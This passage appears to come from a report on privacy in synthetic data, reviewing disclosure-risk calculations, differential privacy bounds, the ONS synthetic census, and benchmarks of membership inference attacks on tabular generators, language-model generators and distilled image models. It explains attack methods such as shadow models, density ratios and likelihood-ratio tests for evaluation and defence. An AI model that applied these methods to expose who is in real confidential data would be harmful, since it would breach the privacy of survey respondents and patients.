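The method also becomes computationally demanding as the data grow. *Disclosure risk evaluation for fully synthetic categorical data* (Hu, Reiter and Wang, 2014) applied it to American Community Survey answers from 10,000 people in North Carolina. *Bayesian Estimation of Attribute and Identification Disclosure Risks in Synthetic Data* (Hu, 2018) gives the details. The survey data covered 14 questions, with 8,709,120 possible combinations of answers. For each person, the intruder considered only the true combination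 and the 34 that differed from it in one answer. Leaving out the others can only raise the probability of the true one, so the result is an upper limit on the risk. To avoid refitting the model for every candidate, the researchers reweighted parameter values drawn from the original fit.

Hu defends the assumption of a nearly all-knowing intruder by arguing that a file safe against him should also be safe against anyone who knows less. The review covers only identity and attribute disclosure. An agency could extend the method to membership disclosure by adding to the intruder's list of candidates the possibility that the target was not in the source data.

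### Synthesizers that add no deliberate noise

Most agencies' synthesizers have no differential privacy guarantee, but drawing records at random already adds some noise. Neunhoeffer, Latner and Drechsler prove in *On the Formal Privacy Guarantees of Synthetic Data* that this noise can be enough for a formal guarantee in a very simple case, where the data are a single column of numbers and the synthesizer draws from a bell curve.

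Suppose an agency has test scores for *n* people and limits every score to the range from −*d* to *d*. The variance, σ², is already public. The agency calculates the average score and draws synthetic scores from a normal distribution with that average and variance. Each synthetic score is then the true average plus random noise. This procedure is the Gaussian mechanism, which computer scientists use to publish an average with differential privacy.

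Changing one person's score moves the average by at most 2*d*/*n*. Neunhoeffer and colleagues measure privacy loss with ρ, the parameter of a variant called zero-concentrated differential privacy, which suits bell-shaped noise. For *k* synthetic scores,

$$\rho = \frac{k\,(2d/n)^2}{2\sigma^2}, \qquad \varepsilon = \rho + 2\sqrt{\rho \ln(1/\delta)}.$$

With 1,000 people, a variance of 1 and scores between −4 and 4, releasing 1,000 synthetic scores gives a ρ of 0.032, or an ε of about 1.4 at a δ of one in a million. Releasing 15,625 synthetic scores raises ρ to 0.5 and ε to about 5.8. Releasing more synthetic records reduces privacy because their average gets closer to the real one.

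Rubin's original method puts a limit on this loss. The agency first draws an average from its posterior distribution, which is centered on the real average and has a variance of σ²/*n*. It then generates all the records from that one draw. The draw is itself a Gaussian mechanism, and nothing after it uses the confidential scores again. Its privacy loss is

$$\rho = \frac{(2d/n)^2}{2\sigma^2/n} = \frac{2d^2}{n\sigma^2},$$

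which in the example is again 0.032. (The formula printed in the paper leaves out a division by *n*², apparently by mistake, and makes the loss look far larger.) The agency could generate a million synthetic scores from that draw and ε would still be about 1.4. A developer who needs a large reference set would benefit from such a limit. A second implicate with its own draw would add another 0.032 to ρ.

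The proof requires conditions that real data seldom meet. The scores must be bounded, because a single enormous value could otherwise move the average by any amount. The variance must also be public. Suppose the agency instead estimates it from the data, and all 1,000 people have a score of 0. Every synthetic score is then 0 too. If one person's score changes to 4, the estimated variance becomes positive and the synthetic scores differ from one another. Anyone can tell the two synthetic files apart, so no finite ε holds for every possible dataset.

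Neunhoeffer and colleagues derive a bound for this case that uses the estimated variance. Because the bound depends on the confidential data, publishing it could also leak information. They note that this breaks the principle of being open about the protection. A more basic problem is that differential privacy has to hold for all datasets, and a bound derived for one dataset doesn't provide that.

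Real files also have dozens or hundreds of columns. Neunhoeffer and colleagues expect their result to carry over to a multivariate normal model with known variances and correlations, but they expect the case where these are unknown to be much harder. They leave open whether methods without a fixed formula, such as decision trees, can have a guarantee. The usual kind of tree clearly can't have one without changes. It sorts people into small groups and draws synthetic values from the real values in each group, so, as in the urn with an *a* of 0, a value that only one person has can appear only if that person was in the source.

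The simple model leaks little because it estimates one number from 1,000 people. A synthesizer that estimates thousands of numbers, some from a handful of people, gives each person much more influence over the output.

### How accurate statistics reveal membership

A synthesizer that copies no rare values can still expose who was in the source data if it reproduces enough statistics accurately. In *Exposed! A Survey of Attacks on Private Data*, Dwork, Smith and colleagues call membership inference from published statistics "tracing". In the best-known case, from 2008, researchers used summary figures from a genetic study that gave only the frequency of each gene variant among the participants. With a person's DNA and the frequencies in the general population, they could tell whether that person had taken part. The US National Institutes of Health and the Wellcome Trust, a British research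 charity, then changed their rules on access to such figures.

Tracing works because every participant pulls the results slightly toward their own answers. Take a survey of *n* people with *d* yes-or-no questions. Let *y_j* be 1 if the target answers yes to question *j* and 0 if not, let *p_j* be the share of yes answers in the population, and let *q_j* be the share in the survey. The attacker calculates

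$$T = \sum_{j=1}^{d} (y_j - p_j)(q_j - p_j).$$

A question adds to the score when the survey differs from the population in the same direction as the target does. For any one question, such a match is nearly all due to chance. Over many questions, the chance differences tend to cancel out, while the target's own small contributions to the survey results add up. If the survey has *d* questions and *n* respondents, the answers are independent, and half the population answers yes to each question, members score on average √(*d*/*n*) standard deviations higher than non-members.

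The number of statistics can grow much faster than the number of questions. A survey with 100 questions has 4,950 pairs of questions, and a useful synthetic file should preserve how the answers in each pair are related. The table shows the true positive rate of this attack on a survey of 1,000 people, at a false positive rate of 1 in 1,000. These rates hold if answers are independent and the synthesizer reproduces the listed statistics except for the random error of drawing a finite number of records.

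| Statistics preserved | Exact figures published | One synthetic file of 1,000 records | Five such files |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 single questions | 0.3% | 0.2% | 0.3% |
| 100 single questions and 4,950 pairs | 20% | 7% | 15% |

The attack works because the file is accurate about many details of this particular sample. It works even though nobody in this example has a rare answer to any question, and it does not need any synthetic record to match a real one. Averaging several implicates removes some of the random error, which brings the attacker closer to the exact figures.

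Real answers are correlated, so 5,050 statistics contain less information than 5,050 independent ones would, and many synthesizers smooth away some of the relationships between answers. Membership is also harder to detect in a larger survey. With 100,000 people, the true positive rate for exact figures on all questions and pairs of questions falls from 20% to 0.2%, barely above the 0.1% expected from guessing. The risk is highest for detailed files about few people, and many private training sets fit that description.

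Dwork and colleagues point out that a synthetic file can implicitly publish statistics when its makers promise that it preserves them. Limits on releasing accurate statistics therefore apply to synthetic files too. One such limit concerns reconstruction, in which an attacker recovers a secret yes-or-no trait for nearly everyone in the data. If a release lets the attacker estimate how many people have the trait in every possible group within the data, with an error of at most 1% of the whole dataset's size, he can recover the trait correctly for at least 96% of the people in it.

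The proof uses far more groups than anyone could list. Later attacks need only about as many questions as there are people, if the errors are well below 1/√*n* of the dataset (1% for 10,000 people). A synthetic file therefore cannot be both private and accurate for every possible analysis, so the agency has to choose which statistics to preserve.

Differential privacy rules out both tracing and reconstruction when ε is small. According to Dwork and colleagues, the best differentially private methods are about as accurate as any method that prevents these attacks can be. Preventing them therefore requires some loss of accuracy, whichever method the agency uses.

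### A census file with protection built in

The UK's Office for National Statistics made a synthetic version of the 2011 Census of England and Wales, linked to deaths registered up to 2019, by choosing which statistics to preserve and adding noise to them. The source data has about 55 million rows and 60 columns. The ONS Data Science Campus explains that the office had earlier considered differential privacy for its published tables but decided it would lose too much accuracy. For the synthetic file, it used MST (maximum spanning tree), a general version of the method that won a 2018 US government competition on private synthetic data.

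MST works with tables of counts and has four steps:

1. It counts how often each value occurs in each column and adds noise to the counts. This uses a third of the privacy budget.
2. It estimates from these noisy counts what the table for every pair of columns would look like if the program never measured it. It then chooses pairs for which the estimate is poor, partly at random, until they link all the columns together. This uses another third.
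3. It adds noise to the tables for the chosen pairs, with the remaining third.
4. It fits a model to all the noisy tables and draws synthetic people from the model, without using the confidential data again.

The office set δ at one in 100 million. To choose ε, it started from a rule familiar to the people responsible for the data, under which published tables may have to disguise counts of up to ten. They agreed that the noise should have a standard deviation of at least 10, which would have allowed an ε of up to 6.35. The office tried values of ε as high as 20 but saw little improvement above 1, so it chose 1, which gives the noise a standard deviation of about 56. This much noise obscures a count of 3 but barely changes a count of 50,000.

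Unlike OnTheMap's ε of 8.99, an ε of 1 gives a strong limit for every respondent, including someone who died of a very rare disease. The limit would also apply to a student model trained on this file, provided the teacher model had never had access to the respondents' real records.

The guarantee covers the program but not all the decisions around it. Staff measured how realistic the synthetic data were by comparing them with the real records, and data owners could add or remove pairs of columns after reviewing the results. The team also decided to synthesize records for dead people separately from everyone else's because an early version did so badly. One person's record among 55 million is unlikely to have changed these decisions. It would be more likely to do so if a developer tuned a generator in the same way on a few thousand records.

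Much of the detail was lost because of the size of the data rather than the noise. The team's software couldn't handle a table with more than a million cells, so the file doesn't preserve the relationship between the underlying cause of death and the other condition recorded with it. The file has no households, only individuals with some facts about their household. It lists one additional condition per death, although the original data can list several. It also contains some combinations of values that are impossible in real life, because the team couldn't get the software to enforce the rules that exclude them.

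The synthetic data was still accurate for simple purposes. Each column had almost the same distribution as in the real data, and most relationships between two columns survived, including many that the program had not measured directly. When the team trained a classifier to tell real records from synthetic ones, the synthetic data scored about 0.8 on a scale where 1 means the two are indistinguishable.

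The file did worse when the team used it to repeat an earlier study of life expectancy by sex and ethnic group. The estimates for individual groups were reasonable, though slightly too high overall, but the differences between groups were unreliable. Preserving those differences directly would have required a six-variable table, which was too large for the method.

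## Membership attacks on synthetic census, survey and health records

Few synthesizers have a formal bound like the one on the ONS file. For the others, researchers can measure membership leakage directly, by fitting the synthesizer many times with and without a particular person's record. Stadler, Oprisanu and Troncoso (2022), in *Synthetic Data – Anonymisation Groundhog Day*, did this with two public datasets: Adult, a well-known extract of US census data, and records of hospital stays in Texas. Each round of their test has four steps:

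1. The attacker picks a target and knows the target's full record.
2. The data holder draws 999 other people at random and tosses a coin to decide whether the thousandth person is the target or one more stranger.
3. The data holder fits the synthesizer to these 1,000 records and draws 1,000 synthetic ones.
4. The attacker looks at the synthetic file and guesses whether the target was in the source.

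The other people in the data change every round, so this attacker is weaker than the intruder in Reiter and colleagues' calculations, who knows everyone else's record. Stadler and colleagues report the result as a "privacy gain", which is one minus the gap between the true and false positive rates. A gain of 1 means the attacker learned nothing about membership from the file. A gain of 0 means publishing the real records would have left the target no worse off.

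They tried three synthesizers without a formal guarantee. The first, which they call independent histograms, draws each column separately, without preserving relationships between columns. The second is a Bayesian network, in which each column depends on a few others. The third is CTGAN, the neural generator that Little and colleagues compared with decision trees.

Stadler and colleagues picked five targets at random and five outliers by hand from each dataset. For the random targets, the gain was close to 1. The Texas outliers were three patients with extreme charges and two with unusually severe illness and a high risk of death. Four of these five had an average gain below 0.8 when the attacker used simple summary statistics of the synthetic file. For one of them, the gain with CTGAN was below 0.005, so the attacker was right almost every time.

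The attacks on hand-picked outliers show that some people are badly exposed, but not how many. Five random targets are too few to estimate that number. If a fifth of all patients were exposed, a random sample of five would include none of them about a third of the time.

Independent histograms were less safe than they looked. In the census data, every outlier had a gain of at least 0.64 against an attacker who used simple summary statistics. When the attacker used correlations between columns, the lowest gain fell below 0.32, and a different person became the most exposed. This synthesizer doesn't model correlations, but some remain in its output. Stadler and colleagues conclude that a data holder can't predict who will be exposed without knowing which features an attacker will use.

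### Two ways to attack

Stadler and colleagues used an attack that trains comparison synthesizers, often called shadow models. Their attacker had 10,000 other records from the same population. He fitted the data holder's type of synthesizer to random samples of these records, with and without the target, and generated files from each version. He then trained a classifier to tell the two kinds of file apart and applied it to the released file. The classifier can detect any trace of the target that the chosen features capture, such as a category that appears only when the target is in the source data. But the attacker has to know which synthesizer the data holder used and repeat the fitting for every target.

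The second family compares local densities. The attacker needs only the synthetic file and a reference set, meaning other records from the same population. If *p_S(x)* is the density of synthetic records around the target's record *x*, and *p_R(x)* is the density of reference records there, the score is

$$\frac{p_S(x)}{p_R(x)}.$$

A high score means that the synthetic file has more people like the target than the population would lead one to expect. Take two invented targets, an attacker with 10,000 reference records, and a synthetic file of 1,000:

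| | Lena, a clerk in her thirties | Otto, an 88-year-old beekeeper |
|---|---|---|
| Similar reference records | 500 (5%) | 10 (0.1%) |
| Similar synthetic records | 50 (5%) | 4 (0.4%) |
| Density ratio | 1 | 4 |

An attacker who looked only at the synthetic file would pick Lena, who has many more lookalikes there. The ratio points to Otto instead.

A ratio of 4 is still far from proof. Suppose the source has 1,000 people and the synthesizer reproduces its local frequencies, apart from the randomness of drawing records. The source contains an average of one person like Otto without him and two with him. The synthetic file then has four or more records like his about 17% of the time if he is a member and about 7% of the time if he isn't. Lena's record only raises the expected number of records like hers from 50 to 51, while the actual number typically varies by about ten by chance. At the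 same 7% false positive rate, the attacker would detect her about 8% of the time.

Both families of attack exploit the influence of individual records on the results, which is also what makes tracing possible. The density attack is harder to carry out on data with many columns, because most regions then contain hardly any records from which to estimate the two densities.

### Attacks on differentially private synthesizers

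Stadler and colleagues also tested PrivBayes, a Bayesian network with added noise, and PATE-GAN, a neural generator based on PATE's noisy votes. Both have a formal privacy guarantee. At ε = 0.1, that guarantee limits the gap between the true and false positive rates to e^0.1 − 1, or about 0.105. The privacy gain should therefore be at least 0.89, but it was below 0.1 for two of the five Texas outliers.

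The privacy guarantee was sound in theory, but the published software violated it. Both programs read the range of each numeric column and the possible values of each category directly from the confidential data, without adding noise. A patient with the highest bill in the file therefore widened the range, and the attacker could detect the difference. When Stadler and colleagues rewrote the programs to take this information from elsewhere, most outliers had the protection the guarantee promised.

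The repair made the synthetic data much less accurate. With ranges taken from another year's patients, the ordinary Bayesian network produced average accommodation charges of about $218,000 to $232,000, when the real average was around $10,000. Taking the ranges from its own data instead cut the typical error from $215,000 to $9,000. But when the private version's ranges were set that way, three of the five outliers had a gain of 0.35 or less at every ε tested. Categories are easier for a statistical agency, because its codebook lists the valid answers before anyone responds. For dollar amounts, the agency would have to choose a cap without looking at the data.

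A different attack works on synthesizers that preserve selected tables of counts, which statisticians call marginals. Golob (2024), in *Privacy Vulnerabilities in Marginals-based Synthetic Data*, attacked three differentially private synthesizers of this kind: PrivBayes, RAP and MST, the method used to make the ONS census file. The attack assumes the attacker knows which synthesizer the data holder used and has records from the same population.

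He first runs the synthesizer on samples of his own records to learn which tables it tends to measure. If it chooses the table of age by income in 48 of 50 runs, he gives that table a weight of 0.96. For each table *i*, he then compares how common the target's combination of values is in the synthetic file, *s_i*, and in his own records, *a_i*. The total score is

$$\sum_i w_i \, \frac{s_i}{a_i}.$$

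If the target's age and income occur together in 0.6% of synthetic records and 0.3% of the attacker's records, that table adds 0.96 × 2 = 1.92. This is again a density ratio, but it uses only the features the synthesizer measured. The attack also takes much less computation than the one by Stadler and colleagues, because the same trial runs work for every target.

The method won SNAKE, an international membership inference competition, in November 2023. Golob reports that it works very well when ε is large and weakens as ε falls. An attacker could meet both assumptions for the ONS file, since the office has described its method publicly and other samples of census records exist. But the file's ε of 1 keeps any such attack weak, no matter how well the attacker predicts the tables. Golob also used training sets as small as 100 records, compared with the 55 million behind the ONS file.

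### What happens across dozens of datasets

Two datasets are too few to compare synthesizers. In *Synth-MIA*, Ward, Wang and colleagues (2025) ran nine generators on 48 public datasets, five times each. For each run, they trained the generator on 80% of the records, used 10% as non-members and kept 10% as the reference set. Their attacker didn't know which generator had produced the synthetic file. They tried a range of attacks on each file and kept the result of the most successful one.

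The table gives the average true positive rate at two false positive rates. The last column shows a common distance check, the share of training records that are closer to a synthetic record than to a reference record.

| Generator | Type | TPR at 1% FPR | TPR at 10% FPR | Distance check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RealTabFormer | language model trained on the table | 7.2% | 22.4% | 0.774 |
| TabSyn | diffusion model | 5.8% | 18.6% | 0.758 |
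| Adversarial random forests | decision trees | 4.8% | 17.5% | 0.765 |
| TVAE | neural autoencoder | 4.4% | 16.6% | 0.758 |
| TabDDPM | diffusion model | 3.9% | 15.6% | 0.752 |
| AdsGAN | GAN | 4.1% | 15.4% | 0.751 |
| CTGAN | GAN | 3.9% | 15.4% | 0.752 |
| PATE-GAN, ε = 1 | GAN with differential privacy | 3.8% | 14.8% | 0.742 |
| Normalizing flows | other neural model | 3.7% | 14.6% | 0.754 |

The GANs in the table work like the DC-GAN. A diffusion model learns to turn random noise into a realistic record in many small steps. Generators that produced better data generally leaked more, as did those trained on smaller datasets. Making the synthetic file two or three times as large had only a small effect on leakage.

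The ranking is more trustworthy than the rates. Keeping only the best of many attacks inflates the rates, especially when there are few non-members, because some attacks do well by luck. Ward and colleagues report that every generator made 2% to 5% of the training set "perfectly detectable", meaning that an attack found those members before wrongly flagging any non-member. But a dataset of 500 records leaves only 50 non-members for the test. If ten attacks guessed independently at random, the best would find about 6% of the members before its first false positive. With 1,000 non-members, it would find about 0.3%. The share of people actually exposed could therefore be well below 2% for some generators.

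The result for PATE-GAN has the same problem. At ε = 1, Ward and colleagues found a true positive rate of 19% with no false positives on the ten datasets where PATE-GAN leaked most. They present this as a failure of a conservative differentially private generator, but if the privacy guarantee held, the true positive rate at zero false positives could not exceed the small allowance δ. Either the software has a flaw, perhaps like the one Stadler and colleagues found in another version of PATE-GAN, or much of the 19% comes from selecting the best attack and then the worst ten datasets, and the published averages don't show which.

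### No attack is best everywhere

In *Ensembling Membership Inference Attacks Against Tabular Generative Models*, Ward, Yang and colleagues (2025) compared eight attacks on 2,565 synthetic files, from nine generators and 57 datasets, to see whether a tester could simply use the strongest one. The most successful attack, which checks whether the target's nearest neighbors are mostly synthetic or mostly reference records, came first on only 16.2% of the files. In an example with TabSyn, pairs of attacks often disagreed on the membership of 20% to 40% of the people.

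Combining the attacks worked better on average. On 90.6% of the files, a randomly chosen combination ranked members above non-members better than a randomly chosen single attack did. Single attacks still came first more often on some files, so a tester who wants the worst case also has to run them separately.

Even the ranking of the attacks varies from study to study. Gen-LRA measures how much more probable the synthetic file becomes when the target's record is added to the reference set. It ranked behind four other single attacks in the ensemble benchmark. In Ward (2026), *Membership Inference Attacks Against Tabular Synthetic Data Under Conservative Threat Models*, a doctoral dissertation, it came first more than twice as often as any other attack across 1,525 runs on 35 datasets. An agency that tries one attack and finds no leakage has therefore learned very little, and this includes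 the nearest-neighbor test in the doctorate survey trial.

### Agency methods and neural generators under the same attack

Only a few experiments run the same attack on both kinds of synthesizer, and their results differ on which is safer. In the Texas data, three of the five outliers had a gain below 0.3 under CTGAN in the attack based on summary statistics. With independent histograms, their gain was as high as 0.77. The simple method protected these three people better, but it did poorly on the census data.

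Of the generators Synth-MIA tested, adversarial random forests are the most similar to the agencies' decision trees. They leaked a little more than the GANs and one of the diffusion models, and less than TabSyn and RealTabFormer. However, they build their trees differently from the agencies' sequential method, which predicts one column at a time. Neither Stadler and colleagues nor Synth-MIA tested that method.

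In the doctorate survey trial, which used 50 variables, the nearest-neighbor attack worked much better against decision trees than against the two neural or copula-based synthesizers, but the trees also reproduced the data far better. In all three comparisons, whether a synthesizer is statistical or neural seems to matter less than how closely it follows its source data. An agency can't assume its files are safe just because it uses older methods.

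Traditional editing also protected patients unevenly. Stadler and colleagues applied a procedure described by NHS England that removes rare categories, caps high values and merges small groups. It fully protected some of the five Texas outliers but left three with a gain of 0.3 or less under at least one attack. The Bayesian network raised the gain for those three to at least 0.48 against the attack based on summary statistics. But it lowered the gain to 0.62 against the attack based on correlations for another patient, whom editing had fully protected.

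### Generators that read the records directly

A large language model can produce synthetic records without being trained on the real table if the user puts some of its rows in the prompt and asks for more like them. *Risk In Context* (Byun, Lin and colleagues, 2025) tested this on 35 public datasets, with only 32, 64 or 128 real rows available. It compared this method with generators trained on the same rows, and kept the best result from 13 membership attacks.

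At a false positive rate of 1%, the average true positive rate was 18.1% for LLaMA 3.3 70B, a language model from 2024. It was 5.4% for GPT-4o mini and 6.0% for TabPFN v2, a model pre-trained on many small tables. The three neural generators trained from scratch ranged from 4.2% to 6.1%. Byun and colleagues mention a gap of up to 54 percentage points between LLaMA and the safest neural generator, but the average gap was about 14 points. Of the three pre-trained models, only LLaMA had a clearly higher rate than the neural generators, so the results don't show that pre-trained models as a group leak more. SMOTE, an old method that creates records by interpolating between real neighbors, had a much higher rate than all of them, at 43.8%.

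Measured leakage fell as the number of rows grew, but for GPT-4o mini, luck alone could produce most of the fall. Byun and colleagues measured leakage by the area under the curve (AUC), the probability that an attack gives a random member a higher score than a random non-member. Guessing gives 0.5. For GPT-4o mini, the best attack's AUC fell from 0.617 with 32 rows to 0.563 with 128. With 1,000 non-members, the best of 13 independent random guessers would average about 0.59 with 32 members and 0.55 with 128. LLaMA's AUC fell from 0.713 to 0.625, and both values are well above those levels.

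On the four datasets with the most leakage, asking LLaMA for ten rows at a time lowered the AUC from 0.814 to 0.702. For people with rare values, it fell from 0.979 to 0.740. Leakage fell because the synthetic data left out rare values, and Byun and colleagues found that the data also lost most of its remaining similarity to the correlations in the real data. Language models have improved much since then, so these figures are a poor guide to current models. The risk remains, because a model that has the real rows in its prompt can copy them.

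Ward gives another reason to test such generators separately. Language models write a record as text, so they can memorize strings of digits, such as an exact account balance. An attack that treats the balance as a quantity may miss this memorization. Ward's attack compares the digits themselves. For some generators, it separated members from non-members almost perfectly.

### Bank transactions and linked census records

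MIDST, a competition run by the Vector Institute, a Canadian AI institute, tested attacks on synthetic bank records. Shafieinejad, He and colleagues (2026), in *MIDST Challenge at SaTML 2025*, describe how the organizers trained diffusion models on samples of 20,000 transactions from a Czech bank. Contestants received 30 practice models with the answers, and then attacked new ones without them. The winning team's true positive rates, at a false positive rate of 10%, were:

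| What the attacker had | Transactions only | Transactions and linked tables |
|---|---|---|
| Synthetic file only | 25% | 23% |
| Synthetic file and the model | 46% | 35% |

The organizers scored the final entries on models whose answers the contestants had never seen, so luck is a much smaller concern than in the benchmarks. They ranked entries at a 10% false positive rate. At that rate, an attacker with only the synthetic file identified about 25% of members, two and a half times as many as by guessing. The attacker's accusations would be right 71% of the time if half the targets were members, but only 22% of the time if one in ten were. The published results don't show whether anyone could identify a few members with near certainty.

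*MIA-EPT* (German, Samira and colleagues, 2025) took second place in one part of the contest. The attack trained models on the synthetic file to predict each column from the others, then applied them to the target's real record. If the generator had memorized the target, the predictions should be unusually accurate. A classifier trained on practice synthesizers then used the pattern of errors to guess whether the target was in the generator's training data. The attack reached a true positive rate of 20% at a false positive rate of 10%.

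Most contestants attacked TabDDPM, and those who also tried TabSyn did better against TabDDPM. In Synth-MIA, however, TabSyn leaked more. The contestants had practice versions of the models, while the attackers in Synth-MIA didn't know which generator they faced. Which generator is safer may therefore depend on the attacker.

Membership in MIDST also refers to a transaction, not a person. The bank had about 5,300 clients and a million transactions, or roughly 190 per client. Someone who wants to know whether a client is in the data can use all of that client's transactions together.

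*Finding Connections* (Ward, Wang and Cheng, 2026) developed an attack for that case. The attacker trains a neural network on the synthetic file to summarize each person, or other unit, together with all linked records, then measures how close the target's summary is to the nearest synthetic one. The attacker needs no reference set and doesn't know the generator. One of the three test datasets was a California census extract, with 1,000 units in the source and 1,000 held out.

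| California extract | RelDiff (diffusion) | ClavaDDPM (diffusion) | RealTabFormer (language model) |
|---|---|---|---|
| TPR at 0.1% FPR, best single-table attack | 1% | 1% | 0% |
| TPR at 0.1% FPR, linked-record attack | 17% | 9% | 0% |
| AUC, best single-table attack | 0.67 | 0.79 | 0.57 |
| AUC, linked-record attack | 0.64 | 0.69 | 0.52 |

The linked-record attack looks weaker by AUC, which averages over everyone, but it is far more dangerous at a low false positive rate. Even if only one target in ten were a member, about 95% of the targets it flagged as members against RelDiff would be members, which meets the reliability standard that Jebreel and colleagues used for attacks on classifiers. With 1,000 non-members, though, a false positive rate of 0.1% depends on a single false positive.

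RealTabFormer, the leakiest generator in Synth-MIA, was the safest here because it reproduced the California data badly, including the number of linked records per unit, which left less for the attack to exploit. The attack also failed completely against RelDiff on an airline dataset. For a statistical agency, the results matter most when a file keeps households or work histories together. The ONS census file contains only separate individuals, which makes it somewhat less useful but avoids this risk.

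### Would a distance check have caught it?

In Synth-MIA, the distance check ranked the generators in roughly the same order as the attacks did when averaged over all 48 datasets. But for individual files, it explained only about 5% of the variation in the best attack's AUC (a correlation of 0.225). TabSyn and TVAE had the same average distance score, but at a false positive rate of 0.1% the attacks found 4.4% of TabSyn's training records and 3.0% of TVAE's.

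The test's design may have made the check look worse than it is. The synthetic file was about eight times as large as the reference set, so most training records would be closer to a synthetic record than to a reference record even if the generator had memorized nobody. The check might do better if the two sets were the same size, but it would still average over everyone.

The California results show that a distance test can miss how confidently an attacker can identify members, even when the test uses held-out records. Against RelDiff, the best single-table attack found no members without also flagging a non-member, while the linked-record attack found about 150 of the 1,000. Staff who had compared single rows would have seen some leakage on average, but would not have known that particular members could be identified with confidence.

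### How well the experiments represent an agency's files

Most of these experiments used far fewer records than a national agency would. Stadler and colleagues fitted their synthesizers to 1,000 people and Byun and colleagues to at most 128, while the 2015 SIPP file covered 783,781. Most people have more lookalikes in a larger file, so Lena would be safer there. Otto might not be, because a larger survey also includes rarer people, and a file with hundreds of columns leaves many respondents without any close match. Private training sets in the distillation experiments had 10,000 to 25,000 records, so MIDST is close to them in size.

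The experiments also had to use public data in place of confidential data. Public extracts have fewer columns than the originals and have usually already been protected, for example by capping incomes or merging categories. An agency's confidential file may therefore contain people who are easier to detect than anyone in Adult. The difference shrinks if the agency caps and merges values before fitting the synthesizer, as Yu recommends.

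How much an attacker would know is less certain. In all these experiments he has the target's full record, which few neighbors or employers would have. Ward and colleagues also consider it unrealistic to assume that he knows the synthesizer, because the data holder can keep it secret. But agencies often publish their methods so that researchers can judge how far to trust the data. An attacker may also find a good reference set for a general survey among older public files, though one for a rare disease or a single bank's customers would be much harder to get.

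Agency staff can run the strongest attacks themselves without settling these questions first, because they have the confidential records, the synthesizer and the complete list of respondents. If those attacks fail, an outsider with less information is unlikely to do better with the same methods.

### One file, or the model behind it

In January 2026, the privacy researchers Georgi Ganev and Emiliano De Cristofaro argued that data holders should judge anonymity by the model that generates synthetic data, not by a single dataset drawn from it. This conflicts with common practice, since replicated uniques, distance checks and the agencies' linkage tests all examine the file an agency plans to release.

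Reiter's leaky sampler shows that a method can be unsafe even when one of its files reveals nothing. When the woman who answered no to everything is in the source data, 37% of the files drawn from the sampler contain no all-no record. A reviewer who checked one of those files would find no trace of her and might approve the sampler, but the next file would probably expose her.

The same thing can happen with modern generators. In the multi-table study, Ward and colleagues trained ClavaDDPM three times on the same California records. The attack found 9% of the members on average at a false positive rate of 0.1%, but the standard deviation across runs was 8 percentage points, so one run could easily pass a test that another would fail.

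An agency that releases one file and then deletes the model can reasonably reply that outsiders will only ever see that file, and that staff can estimate what it reveals, as the calculation by Reiter and colleagues shows. But if staff check the file against the confidential records and release it only if it passes, they are using those records again. Their decision is then part of the procedure and can also reveal information about the records.

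The reply is weaker for a developer who keeps the generator and draws more records whenever a student model needs them. That developer has to test the generator over many fits and many draws, as Stadler and colleagues did, or give it a differential privacy bound that covers every file it could produce.

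## Experiments on models distilled with generated records

Releasing only the student gives outsiders less to work with than releasing a synthetic file. Zhao and Zhang tested how much this helps by attacking only the finished model. With a student trained entirely on generated images, their attack still found 43% of the private images they had deliberately made easy to detect, while wrongly flagging 1 in 1,000 non-members.

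### Testing with wrong labels

Zhao and Zhang randomly picked 500 of the 50,000 training images in CIFAR-10 and gave each a wrong label, such as "truck" for a frog. The other 49,500 images were always in the private set. For most methods they trained 32 models, and each of the 500 images was in the private set for half of them. Every released model was a ResNet-18, a common image classifier that is far more accurate than the AlexNet used in the 2019 experiments.

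Their attack, LiRA (likelihood ratio attack), needs comparison models. Suppose that models trained with the mislabeled frog give "truck" a probability of about 90%, and models trained without it give about 1%. The attacker fits a bell curve to each group's scores, then checks which curve better fits the target model's score. Each of the 32 models serves as the target once. That gives 8,000 cases in which an image was a member and 8,000 in which it wasn't, so a false positive rate of 0.1% means that the attack wrongly identifies eight non-members as members.

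Mislabeled images make good test cases because a model can't learn their labels from the rest of the data. If a frog is labeled "truck", nothing in the other 49,500 images supports that label, so a model that leans toward "truck" must have memorized the image. Aerni, Zhang and Tramèr (2024), in *Evaluations of Machine Learning Privacy Defenses are Misleading*, checked how well such images stand in for the most exposed real ones. They trained 20,000 models, each on a random half of CIFAR-10, to measure each image's risk separately. At a false positive rate of 0.1%, the attack found the most exposed image 99.9% of the time, while the usual figure for the whole dataset was about 4%. Many of the most exposed images were already mislabeled or showed something odd, such as a boat on land. A set of 500 deliberately mislabeled images gave nearly the same result as the single most exposed image and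 needed only 64 models.

The percentages from these tests therefore measure the danger to the most exposed members, not how many members are exposed. A method that scores 43% might endanger a handful of people in a private set or several hundred.

### What the finished models revealed

The table gives the main results. "Members found" is the true positive rate on the mislabeled images at a false positive rate of 0.1%, and the last column compares training time with that of an ordinary model.

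| How the released model was trained | Test accuracy | Members found | Training time |
|---|---|---|---|
| On the private set, no defense | 94.78% | 100% | 1× |
| On 20,000 selected private images | 92.57% | 72.94% | 2.9× |
| Data-free distillation | 92.09% | 43.38% | 2.9× |
| On images from a fine-tuned diffusion model | 82.64% | 12.65% | 385× |
| On condensed images, started from outside images | 80.42% | 0.18% | 40× |
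| With noise in training, more accurate version | 90.36% | 9.31% | 1.9× |
| With noise in training, less accurate version | 83.26% | 0.40% | 0.4× |

Data-free distillation, in which the teacher guides the generator, gave some protection compared with releasing the teacher. But even if only one target in ten were a member, about 98% of the images an attacker flagged as members would be correctly identified.

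The last two rows use DP-SGD, the standard way to train a model with differential privacy. It limits how far any one record can move the model at each step, then adds noise. Zhao and Zhang used so little noise that ε was about 180 million for the more accurate version and 44 million for the other. These values guarantee nothing, so the low leakage in both rows is an experimental result, like those in the other rows. Apparently even a little noise makes it hard for a model to memorize a single odd image.

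The diffusion images did badly against this baseline. The less accurate DP-SGD model was slightly better on test images, exposed about one thirtieth as many members, and trained in a tiny fraction of the time. The student trained by data-free distillation exposed nearly five times as many members as the more accurate DP-SGD model, but it was also 1.7 points more accurate, and Aerni and colleagues found that DP-SGD also protects poorly when tuned to reach about 92% accuracy. They suspect that some leakage is unavoidable at that level, because a model can classify rare kinds of images correctly only by memorizing the few examples it has. Zhao and Zhang conclude that none of the methods offers a better trade-off than DP-SGD. Their results clearly support this for the diffusion images, but they would need a DP-SGD model of the same accuracy to show it for data-free distillation.

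Choosing private records for their usefulness can favor those that are vulnerable to attack. The rule used to select the 20,000 private images favors images that a model keeps forgetting during training, since these tend to be the most useful for training. It selected 74% of the mislabeled images, compared with the 40% expected from random selection, and the attack then found nearly all of the mislabeled images selected.

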